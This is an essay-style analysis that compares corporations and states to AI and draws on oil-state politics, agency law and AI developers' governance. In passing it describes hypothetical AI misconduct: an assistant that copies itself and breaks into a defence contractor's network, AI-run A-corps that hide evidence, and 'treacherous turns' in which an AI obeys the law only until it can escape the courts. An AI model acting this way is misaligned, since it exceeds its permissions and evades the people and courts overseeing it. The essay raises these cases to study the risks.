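In a talk at a hackers' congress, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs". He compared them with the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, whatever that does to people. Companies have different official purposes, such as brewing beer or selling insurance, but all need revenue to survive, much as in Kuipers's account. Revenue is therefore what AI researchers call an instrumental goal, one that helps an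 agent achieve almost any other goal.

A company such as a brewery has to cover its costs, but it doesn't have to sacrifice everything else to revenue. Stross says that making money is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals, but mammals don't try to breathe as much as possible. He also grants that real companies have several aims at once, including whatever the people in charge want.

Stross finds a closer match for the paperclip maximiser in the car industry combined with oil companies, road builders and insurers. He says this system kills about one and a quarter million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of selling cars. But the system has no procedure for making decisions, so on List and Pettit's account it is not an agent. Nobody chooses its results, just as nobody chooses the results of the wheat market. If Stross is right that the system causes these deaths,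 a system can do great harm without being an agent.

An earlier blog post, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, suggests how a system that had served people well might stop doing so. In its account, companies long made profits mainly by inventing things people wanted, but once they were powerful enough, they could reshape the world to suit themselves instead, partly through politics. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might likewise be helpful until it found an easier way to reach that goal. The post presents this as a hasty thought with many caveats, and the history doesn't fit it very well, because companies used both methods from early on. In 1695, for example, the English Parliament investigated the East India Company for bribing politicians.

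In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) extends the comparison to states. He thinks modern states and corporations are more like smart machines than ancient Rome, mainly because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except prosperity, so he infers that they share a blueprint that works whoever lives there. Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* reports that Runciman compares the state to a general AI, which serves many purposes, and adds that a corporation is more like a narrow AI, which serves only a few.

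Runciman attributes to these machines much of the fall in poverty and disease, but also world wars and colonial exploitation. This record is better evidence that they are powerful artificial agents than that they are misaligned. Whether they are misaligned depends on whose wishes count. Scott Paper served its shareholders very well but its dismissed workers very badly, and an AI that helps its user cheat someone else would raise the same question.

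### Is AI the wrong thing to fear?

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) says that corporations are machines without insight, by which he means the ability to stop and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole surface of the earth with strawberry fields. Almost any adult would question that plan. The people who run a company may have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. Chiang finds it ironic that technologists want to give AI friendly goals when nobody made sure that the goals of Facebook and Amazon served the public. He worries far more about these companies' market power than about a superintelligent AI, and he suspects that technologists who fear such an AI have modelled it on their own companies.

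Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts that companies and AI resemble each other but denies that this makes AI safe. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, and nobody takes the existence of stars as evidence that fusion power is impossible. On the point about insight, it argues that Facebook is made up of people who know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no business reason to act on that knowledge. An AI could similarly understand what people value and not care. Companies full of sensible people can act senselessly, which is some reason to expect that a clever AI could too.

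Some commenters objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only used AI as a comparison. That is fair to most of the essay, but Chiang also doubts that fears of AI reflect a real threat. His evidence is mainly the limits of AI in 2017, when no robot could walk into a stranger's kitchen and scramble some eggs. Another commenter thought the two dangers were connected, because profit-seeking companies are the most likely to build very powerful AI. If so, anyone who accepts Chiang's criticism of these companies has more reason to worry about what they build.

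People who compare corporations to AI often leave out governments, as a commenter on *The UFAI among us* complained. The physicist Garrett Lisi includes them in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*. He calls corporations sociopaths, but expects machine-run companies to obey the law and look after their customers, because the machines would have to earn money to pay for their hardware and electricity. He thinks machine-run governments would be "much more hazardous", because governments write their own laws and compete through taxation, punishment and war.

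Lisi's argument works as long as the company needs willing customers, and he says that machines would have a reason to cater to people "at least for a while". The argument also depends on what powers an institution has, whatever its legal form. The East India Company was a corporation, but it had a large army and, from 1765, collected Bengal's taxes. A government that voters can remove might be less dangerous than a company like that, whether people or machines were running it.

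### What companies cannot do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares companies with a superintelligent paperclip maximiser in detail and finds that they differ in most of the ways that matter.

| | A company | A superintelligent AI, as Arbital imagines it | Ability or motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks no faster than its staff | Could act before people had time to react | Ability |
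| Copying | Has to hire more people | Could run more copies of itself, or one larger mind | Ability |
| Coordination | Staff misunderstand one another and want different things | Copies could cooperate perfectly | Both |
| Self-improvement | Can change its procedures but not its employees' brains | Could improve the algorithms it thinks with | Mostly ability |
| Rivals | Faces governments and companies of similar strength | Might get far ahead of everybody | Ability, compared with others |
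| Lengths it will go to | Staff have lives and interests of their own | Would do whatever its goal required | Motive |

Companies can do things that no individual can. Boeing designs much better airliners than any one of its engineers could, because the engineers can divide the work. But Arbital suggests that if Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team open to anyone on the internet.

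Some invented figures show why extra staff help so unevenly. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 20 of those days are for steps that each need the result of the one before. If *n* people share the rest of the work perfectly, the project takes:

20 + 80/*n* days

The company needs at least 20 days to finish the project, however many people it hires. An AI that worked fifty times as fast as a person could finish it alone in two days.

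A company can also ask many employees for a plan and choose the best. Suppose the quality of their plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Employees who suggest a plan | Average quality of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |

Going from 1,000 employees to 10,000 adds only 9 points. Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes employees think independently and managers recognise the best plan.

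Companies do improve themselves. A commenter on *The UFAI among us* argued that a present-day company, sent back to the 1950s with only the technology of that time, would soon outdo its competitors with its better methods. But those methods took decades to develop. According to Arbital, companies also show little interest in some improvements within their reach. Very few have set up internal markets where staff bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers.

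Speed also affects whether an AI would have equal rivals. Arbital gives the example of a leading AI project two months ahead of the next one. If its AI began to think a hundred times as fast as people do, it could fit almost seventeen years of work into those two months. But this depends on a sudden jump. If several projects sped up gradually and together, none would necessarily get far ahead.

Corporations also differ from AI in that the people who run them have interests of their own. This is the only difference purely about motive, and it may be the most important for law. Arbital notes that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. So the gap between managers' interests and their company's, which Jensen and Meckling treated as a cost to the owners, also protects everybody else.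 The protection has limits. Arbital says that even a tobacco company's employees would refuse to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips, but people have been much readier to harm strangers for an employer, as Leopold's agents did in the Congo.

All six differences depend at least partly on the staff being human. A company that replaced its employees with AI could work faster and copy its best workers, and it would lose the people who might refuse an order. Its rivals, too, are slow only because they are made up of people. Arbital therefore gives good reasons to distinguish AI from companies made up of people, but they would not apply to a company made up of AI.

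The comparison is also between real companies and an imaginary AI. A paperclip maximiser is defined as an AI that will do anything to make more paperclips, and that definition is not evidence of how likely anyone is to build one.

### Teams of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues tested how well AI agents coordinate by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams, with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, a team under a coordinating agent did about 80% better than a single agent. On planning problems in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

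This is much the same pattern as Boeing's success with aircraft and the internet team's failure at chess. It suggests that the agents of 2025 fell far short of the perfect cooperation imagined on Arbital and shared some weaknesses of human organisations.

A team of AI agents might behave badly even if every agent in it behaves well. Suppose a drug company uses a chain of seven agents to turn a trial report into an advertisement. Each agent shortens the text it receives and keeps 90% of the warnings, which seems reasonable for a summary. The advertisement then contains 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the original warnings. None of the agents lied, but a single agent with the whole report might have noticed that about half of the warnings were missing.

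Voting can have a similar effect. In Pettit's example of the three employees and the pay cut, a vote on each condition produced a result that none of them wanted. Three AI agents that vote separately on each of three kinds of fault in a new product could likewise approve it even though each of them thinks it unsafe.

Adding more agents as inspectors may not help much if they are all copies of one model. If two independent inspectors each miss 10% of faults, together they will miss only 1%. Two copies with the same blind spots will still miss 10%.

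An experimenter could test how much this matters by giving the same task to one agent and to a team of its copies, then scoring the results for both usefulness and harm. It would help to compare equally useful results, since otherwise a team might look worse behaved only because it gets more done, including more of whatever its instructions did not rule out.

### Managing AI as people manage companies

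Smith, who reviewed *The Handover* for the Literary Review, reads Runciman as saying that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI. In the summary given by a Technical University of Munich notice, *Digital Democracies Lecture Series Hosts David Runciman* (2024), he thinks societies have put checks and balances on governments and corporations and now have to make those checks work for AI.

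Stross agrees that such checks can work, and gives the example of regulations that made cars much safer. But he describes two ways they fail. In regulatory capture, an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to watch it, often because the only people who understand the industry have worked in it. Regulatory lag is the delay before the rules catch up. Uber had been operating for years before the European Court of Justice decided in December 2017 that it was a taxi service. An AI that worked much faster than people would make this lag worse.

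Companies also have long experience of giving instructions to people who may not carry them out as intended. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield apply the economics of contracts to AI. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation, and practically all are, because nobody can foresee everything.

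Their example is a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After the designers choose this reward, somebody puts a vase in the way. A robot that only maximizes its reward will knock the vase over if that is the quickest route. A human worker would walk around it, though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows what people normally expect, she may be ashamed to break things, and a court might hold that taking reasonable care was part of the job. Social expectations and the law fill the gaps in her contract in a way that they don't for the robot's reward.

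Offering a stronger reward can make matters worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, paying more for those parts draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers for test results may get better results but less curious students. For an AI that learns from a numerical reward, the unmeasured parts are everything its designers left out of that reward.

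Newer AI systems are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they have probably learned that people dislike broken vases. This fills part of the gap, but a system can learn what people want and still not act on it, as Slate Star Codex points out about Facebook.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for permission, or whether it may hand part of the work to other agents. Employers deal with such problems by offering incentives, monitoring their staff and enforcing the rules. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can follow. He proposes new technical and legal arrangements to make agents' activities more visible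 and settle who is liable for them.

### AI agents with money to lose

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility. A court would have to decide which human was behind the intrusion. To punish the AI itself, the court would also have to decide whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

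Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Its owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. The law would count an action as the A-corp's only if it carried this certificate, much as French counted a decision as a company's only if people in the right posts had made it. Investigators could trace every certified action to a human owner, who might be liable for harm she could reasonably have prevented.

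It is harder to get the AI agents themselves to take care. Arbel and colleagues think an AI's need for resources gives the law leverage over it, though researchers usually treat that need as a danger because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire more. An AI cannot run without computing power, and under Arbel and colleagues' scheme it would hold its computing power and money through an A-corp. If a court can take these away, the AI has a reason to obey the law even if it does not care about the law. It also has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste the A-corp's assets or break the law at its expense. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and disappear. As with the earlier selection argument, selection might also favour less welcome habits, such as hiding evidence.

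The law's leverage over an A-corp depends on how much the A-corp owns. Suppose an A-corp can save $50,000 by skipping a safety check, but skipping it creates a one in ten chance of causing $2 million of damage.

| What the A-corp owns | Most it can pay | Average cost of skipping the check | What it gains by skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

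The richer A-corp does the check and the poorer one skips it. The law professor Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and ordinary companies already exploit it. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a taxi in New York alleged that its owner had split his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. An AI could split a business into ten thousand companies as easily as ten, so lawmakers would probably have to require each A-corp to carry enough insurance to cover the damage it might do.

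The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent crime, because every certified action can be traced to somebody. But when a human company breaks the law, its directors may also go to prison, a threat that doesn't apply to the agents running an A-corp. The threat of losing assets works only while courts can find and seize them. An AI might obey the law until it was strong enough to keep its computers out of the courts' reach, an objection that Arbel and colleagues discuss as "treacherous turns".

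## Would institutions still serve people they no longer need?

People's power over their governments may be limited in the same way as a court's power over an A-corp. If the dependence view is right, AI that did people's work could leave them worse off. No government has had AI like that, but governments with a lot of oil may offer a comparison.

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets its income largely from foreign rents, meaning payments from abroad for something like oil that far exceed the cost of supplying it. A government that owns an oil field can collect billions without taxing most of its citizens. Because the field needs few workers, the government also loses little if its citizens are badly educated.

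### The evidence from oil

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people, did not.

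Part of the reason oil exporters tend to be less democratic may be that people who pay little tax demand less say in how the government spends its money. Countries that relied more on personal and business taxes tended to be more democratic a year later, and accounting for these taxes reduced oil's estimated effect on democracy by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Oil exporters also spent more on their armies, but this explained even less of oil's effect.

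Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparisons between countries can mislead. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used records going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from oil or minerals grew. Of 53 countries that relied on such income, only eight seemed to fit that pattern. In 19 others, democracy and resource income tended to rise together.

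Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed these data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as larger producers.

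This comes close to a good test of the dependence view, because many of these countries already had oil and the change was in who got the money. It is still not conclusive, because democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe in the same years, while many of the largest oil exporters are in the Middle East. Andersen and Ross allowed for the spread of democracy within regions, but they say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. The effect is also modest, since oil income explains only about 3% of the variation in the producers' democracy scores after 1984.

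Cause and effect may also run the other way. In *The Institutions Curse* (2016), Menaldo argued that governments too weak to collect taxes try harder to find oil. Ross still defends a narrower version of his original claim. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he writes that the effect began around 1980, and in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. On average, oil seems to have no effect on existing democracies.

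Norway is the usual example of such a democracy. It had been one for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it puts its oil income into a fund and normally spends only the expected return. But Norway's government still needs its citizens. They pay high taxes, and fuel exports came to about 13% of the economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. So Norway doesn't show that good institutions protect citizens whom the government no longer needs, though people often cite it as evidence of this.

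Botswana is a better test because it held its first national election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its first large diamond deposit. By 1995 its mineral exports equaled 35% of its economy, the highest share on Ross's list. It has continued to hold regular elections, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost one and handed over power. This is some evidence that institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's taxes, though Botswana is a small country and only one case.

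In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that where a few people own most of the wealth, they fear that a democratic majority will tax it away, and that they fear this less when the government can spend oil money instead. This may not carry over to AI, because if private companies own it, a government that wants the money will have to tax the companies' rich owners.

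People can also live well in a country with a low democracy score. Citizens of Qatar pay no income tax and get free health care, and many have comfortable government jobs. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet until 2020 most of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. If a simple version of the dependence view were right, Qatar would treat these workers better than its citizens.

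The Saudi government has less reason to provide for foreign workers than for citizens, because it can easily deport a worker and hire another, whereas its citizens might turn against the ruling family. In early 2011, when revolts were spreading through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on his subjects. A government may therefore pay people whose work it hardly needs, as long as it still needs them to accept its rule.

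### What AI could take over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need as well. In its account, economies and states now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both run on human work and would fail if they neglected people too badly. AI could end that dependence on human work, which would also weaken people's ability to steer. This could happen without any AI rebelling, as long as companies and ministries kept choosing whatever did each job best.

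In the United States, about 60% of national income is paid to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can buy what companies sell because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, wages would fall, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Some people would still have money from shares or the government, but they might have to compete with AI-run companies for land and energy.

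If most taxable income came from AI, a government would be in much the same position as a rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. But an oil exporter still needs people to teach its children and guard its borders, and AI might do that work too.

The need for human soldiers and police matters most if rulers spend money on their people mainly to prevent a revolt. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, as some Soviet commanders did in 1991, and they are less likely to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. Rulers have long tried to get round this. In Bahrain, for example, the security forces that put down mass protests in 2011 with the support of Saudi troops included many recruits from Pakistan and other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make this much easier, because governments could replace soldiers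 who might refuse to fire with automated weapons, and could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they start.

Whether laws would protect people that institutions no longer need depends partly on who applies those laws. At present, officials and judges can notice when a rule produces an absurd result. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will come to draft, interpret and enforce laws, until people need AI to find out what their rights are.

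Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a small example of what automation can do, even with software far simpler than today's AI. From 2015, the government replaced staff checks with automatic calculations to decide who had been overpaid benefits. The calculations assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, which many did not. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Court challenges led the government to drop the method in 2019, four years after it began, and it later repaid the money.

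### A ruler who no longer needs his people

A fuller version of the earlier example, in which a ruler gave up a school once machines had taken over much of the work, shows how far his total spending could fall. Suppose he spends *s* on schools, roads and health care, and the residents then produce 2*k*√*s*, where *k* measures how valuable their work is. He takes half of what they produce in tax, so after paying for the services he has:

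*k*√*s* − *s*

This is largest where *k*/(2√*s*) = 1, so he spends:

*s* = *k*²/4

If *k* is 10, the ruler spends 25, and the residents produce 100 and keep half. Then AI takes over much of their work, which cuts *k* to 2 and brings the ruler an income of 100. He could easily afford to keep spending 25, but he now does best by spending 1.

Suppose instead that the residents can vote, and will remove him unless he leaves them with at least 50, as much as they had before. His cheapest option is to spend 4 on services and pay them 46 in cash. He spends more on services than he otherwise would because services raise the residents' own earnings, which reduces the cash he has to give them.

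| | Before AI | With AI, no vote | With AI and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on services | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| What residents produce | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| What they keep after tax | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| Cash payments to residents | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Ruler's income from AI | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Left for the ruler | 25 | 101 | 54 |

The vote fully protects the residents as long as it lasts. Before AI, it would have cost the ruler nothing, because it was in his interest to spend enough to leave them with 50 anyway. With AI, it costs him 47 a year, so he has a much stronger reason to rig or cancel the election. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that governments would lose less by rolling back civil liberties.

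A law could require the ruler to keep spending 25 on services. That would save the schools, but residents would produce only 20 and keep 10, so a law written for the old economy might not protect their incomes.

Soldiers could make the same demand as the voters if their families lived among the residents, but only while the ruler needed soldiers. The ruler's own affection for the residents might help them less than expected. If he valued a dollar of theirs half as much as a dollar of his own, he would spend 2.25 on services and pay them no cash. A real ruler might become more generous once he had more money than he could use.

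All of this assumes that AI makes people's work less valuable. If AI raised *k* to 12 instead, the ruler would spend 36. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path on which wages grow for some time and then collapse before AI can do everything, so the ruler might spend more at first and less later. If they are right, early wage growth would be weak evidence that people had nothing to fear.

### Would the state then serve itself?

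Kulveit and colleagues also warn that states might become totalitarian and start "optimizing for their own persistence and power". This warning applies the organism view to AI. The example does not support it, because the ruler is the one who gains when the state stops needing its residents. The loss of dependence alone would therefore produce a state that serves the few people who run it, as the control view describes.

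Competition might make states more like organisms. In the example, a ruler who has to satisfy voters has 54 left to spend on computers and weapons, while a rival with no voters has 101. Even a ruler who wants to be generous might not dare. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. But few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945, so this pressure would have to work mostly through fear and imitation, at least at first.

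Rulers might also lose control. If AI systems ran the ministries and the army, and their decisions were too fast or complicated for anyone to follow, a president might sign whatever they recommended. No one could then be sure they could change the state's course or shut part of it down. This would not show that the state wanted to survive, but residents might be unable to distinguish it from a state that did.

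### Living on shares or votes

People who could no longer sell their work might live on what they owned. *Ascended Economy?* suggests that people should always be "the stockholders of last resort". A person has to put money into the first company, so people ultimately own the whole chain, even if that company invests in a second and the second in a third. The essay treats this as uncertain and also describes a possible accidental loop in which one company makes mining robots out of steel and another uses the robots to mine more steel, with no human customers.

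Even without such loops, people who own capital may not keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who pointed out that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Rudolf Laine, another writer on AI, however, argued that newcomers have usually overtaken the rich through talent, and that this would become much harder once the rich could buy talent in the form of AI.

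Most people would have reason to worry whichever of them is right. The poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's shares. A share is also a legal claim, worth something only if a court will enforce it, so shareholders would still depend on a state that might not need them.

In 2025 Laine and Luke Drago published *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays named after the "resource curse", the harm that oil seems to do to countries that have it. They argue that once AI can do the work of companies and governments, these institutions will lose their reason to invest in people, much as some oil states have. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace increasingly senior employees.

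Their remedies include stronger democratic institutions and technical defences against dangerous uses of AI, so that governments do not have to put all AI under central control for safety. They also want AI tools that make people more productive and stay under those people's control, and they have founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build some. In the example, such tools would keep *k* high, so the residents would not have to rely on the ruler handing over 46 every year. This would work only as long as a person with an AI tool was worth more to an employer than the tool alone.

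Others put more trust in the vote, and Alaska's experience gives them some support. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when oil revenue was rising fast, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on that revenue. When politicians asked voters in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83% said no. So people who paid no state income tax still got a share of the state's wealth because they could vote. The vote didn't protect them completely, since the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016 and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

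Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people lived on government payments, they would lose their economic power over the government and become dependent on it. A worker who criticises the government today can usually still earn a living, but someone whose only income is a government payment might keep quiet to avoid losing it. Alaska's dividend does not test this very well, because few residents live on it and federal courts also protect them.

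### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this portray people as too passive. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. When companies replace people with AI, they gain money and influence, which they use to replace more people. But replacing people can also make them angry enough to organise, and Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to lose power without at least attempting a serious revolt.

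Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. These cases show that people resist, but neither group stopped the machines. Parliament made breaking textile machinery punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but notes that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

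Hollywood's screenwriters were more successful. They went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use it. They could win because the studios still needed them, as the dependence view would predict. If that is the reason, resistance has to come early. Jedlička is right that the people in such accounts should fight back, but *Gradual Disempowerment* is partly about why fighting back would stop working.

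People might act early if they see the danger coming. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expecting very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect how people develop or govern it. A prediction that AI will make people powerless could then lead them to prevent that outcome. He thinks the prediction could also divide people, since those who work for AI companies or have grown attached to AI companions may defend AI against those who have lost their jobs to it.

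He also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies. Kulveit and colleagues address a similar point. They say that countries that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect their people might end up weaker than those that did not, so they think protection would need international agreement. They call most limits on AI's influence stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

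Jedlička does not claim to know how such conflicts would end. He acknowledges that a failed revolt might strengthen the people in power for decades, and that events could follow the path described in *Gradual Disempowerment* for a long time before unrest broke out.

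## What AI developers have done when survival and purpose pulled apart

Some companies building advanced AI have promised to put a public purpose ahead of their own business. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

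An ordinary company that puts revenue first may be doing what its owners want. OpenAI and Anthropic promised that they would sometimes give up revenue, so outsiders can compare their conduct with their promises. The comparison is most useful when keeping a promise was expensive, because a company would withdraw a product likely to ruin the business even if it had promised nothing.

### OpenAI in November 2023

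On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit and did not answer to investors. The four remaining directors were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner (Fortune, 2023). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives one reason for their distrust. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety.

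The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in solidarity. Over the weekend the two sides discussed bringing both men back, but the board appointed a new interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, then offered Altman and Brockman their own research division, with jobs for any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

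The letter accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In Toner's account, reported by Fortune (2023), a lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might cause the company to collapse and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign. She maintained that even the company's destruction might fit its mission. *OpenAI leaks confirm the story* points out that this agrees with OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first.

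Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Toner's remark is what we would expect, on the group-agent view, from a director who takes her institution's design seriously. The design gave the board the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and a goal that did not include the company's survival, but no way to make anyone keep working there.

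The control view predicts this case poorly, because anyone who read OpenAI's legal documents beforehand would have said that the board was in charge. Saying afterwards that Altman or Microsoft was in charge would not test the view.

The dependence view explains these events better. OpenAI could not operate without its researchers or Microsoft's computers, and the researchers had a job offer that let them all leave together. The view also explains why most people's interests counted for little even though OpenAI's mission names humanity as the beneficiary, since most people had nothing to withhold from OpenAI.

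The staff were threatening to leave en masse and take their work to Microsoft, which would probably have ended OpenAI as a separate institution. This counts against describing the episode as an organism rejecting directors who were willing to let it die. The staff seem to have cared more about keeping the team and the work together than about the company. Many also owned shares, and investors had been preparing to buy some of these at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In their letter, the staff appealed to the mission, but nobody can say how many would have signed it without the shares.

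### Who can say no now

OpenAI at first planned to separate its business completely from its nonprofit. It gave up that plan in May 2025, The Decoder reports, and in October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

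The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets its safety committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. This power is easier to use than the one the board had in 2023, because the committee can stop a product without dismissing a popular chief executive. But the committee has to choose to intervene. Ordinarily, Altman or his delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

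Most of the people who might overrule Altman also run the business with him. When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on similar terms in September 2026.

The Foundation's shares also affect its incentives. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents them as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to spend on charity if the company succeeds. But if halting a release lowered the company's value by 1%, or about $5 billion at the 2025 valuation, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Even directors who aren't greedy could therefore hesitate to halt one. Niskanen expected even well-meaning officials to want larger budgets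 for much the same reason.

Anthropic separates money from votes more thoroughly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust at first elected one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and can now elect four of seven. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a second special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Neither this share nor the Trust's entitles its holder to any money.

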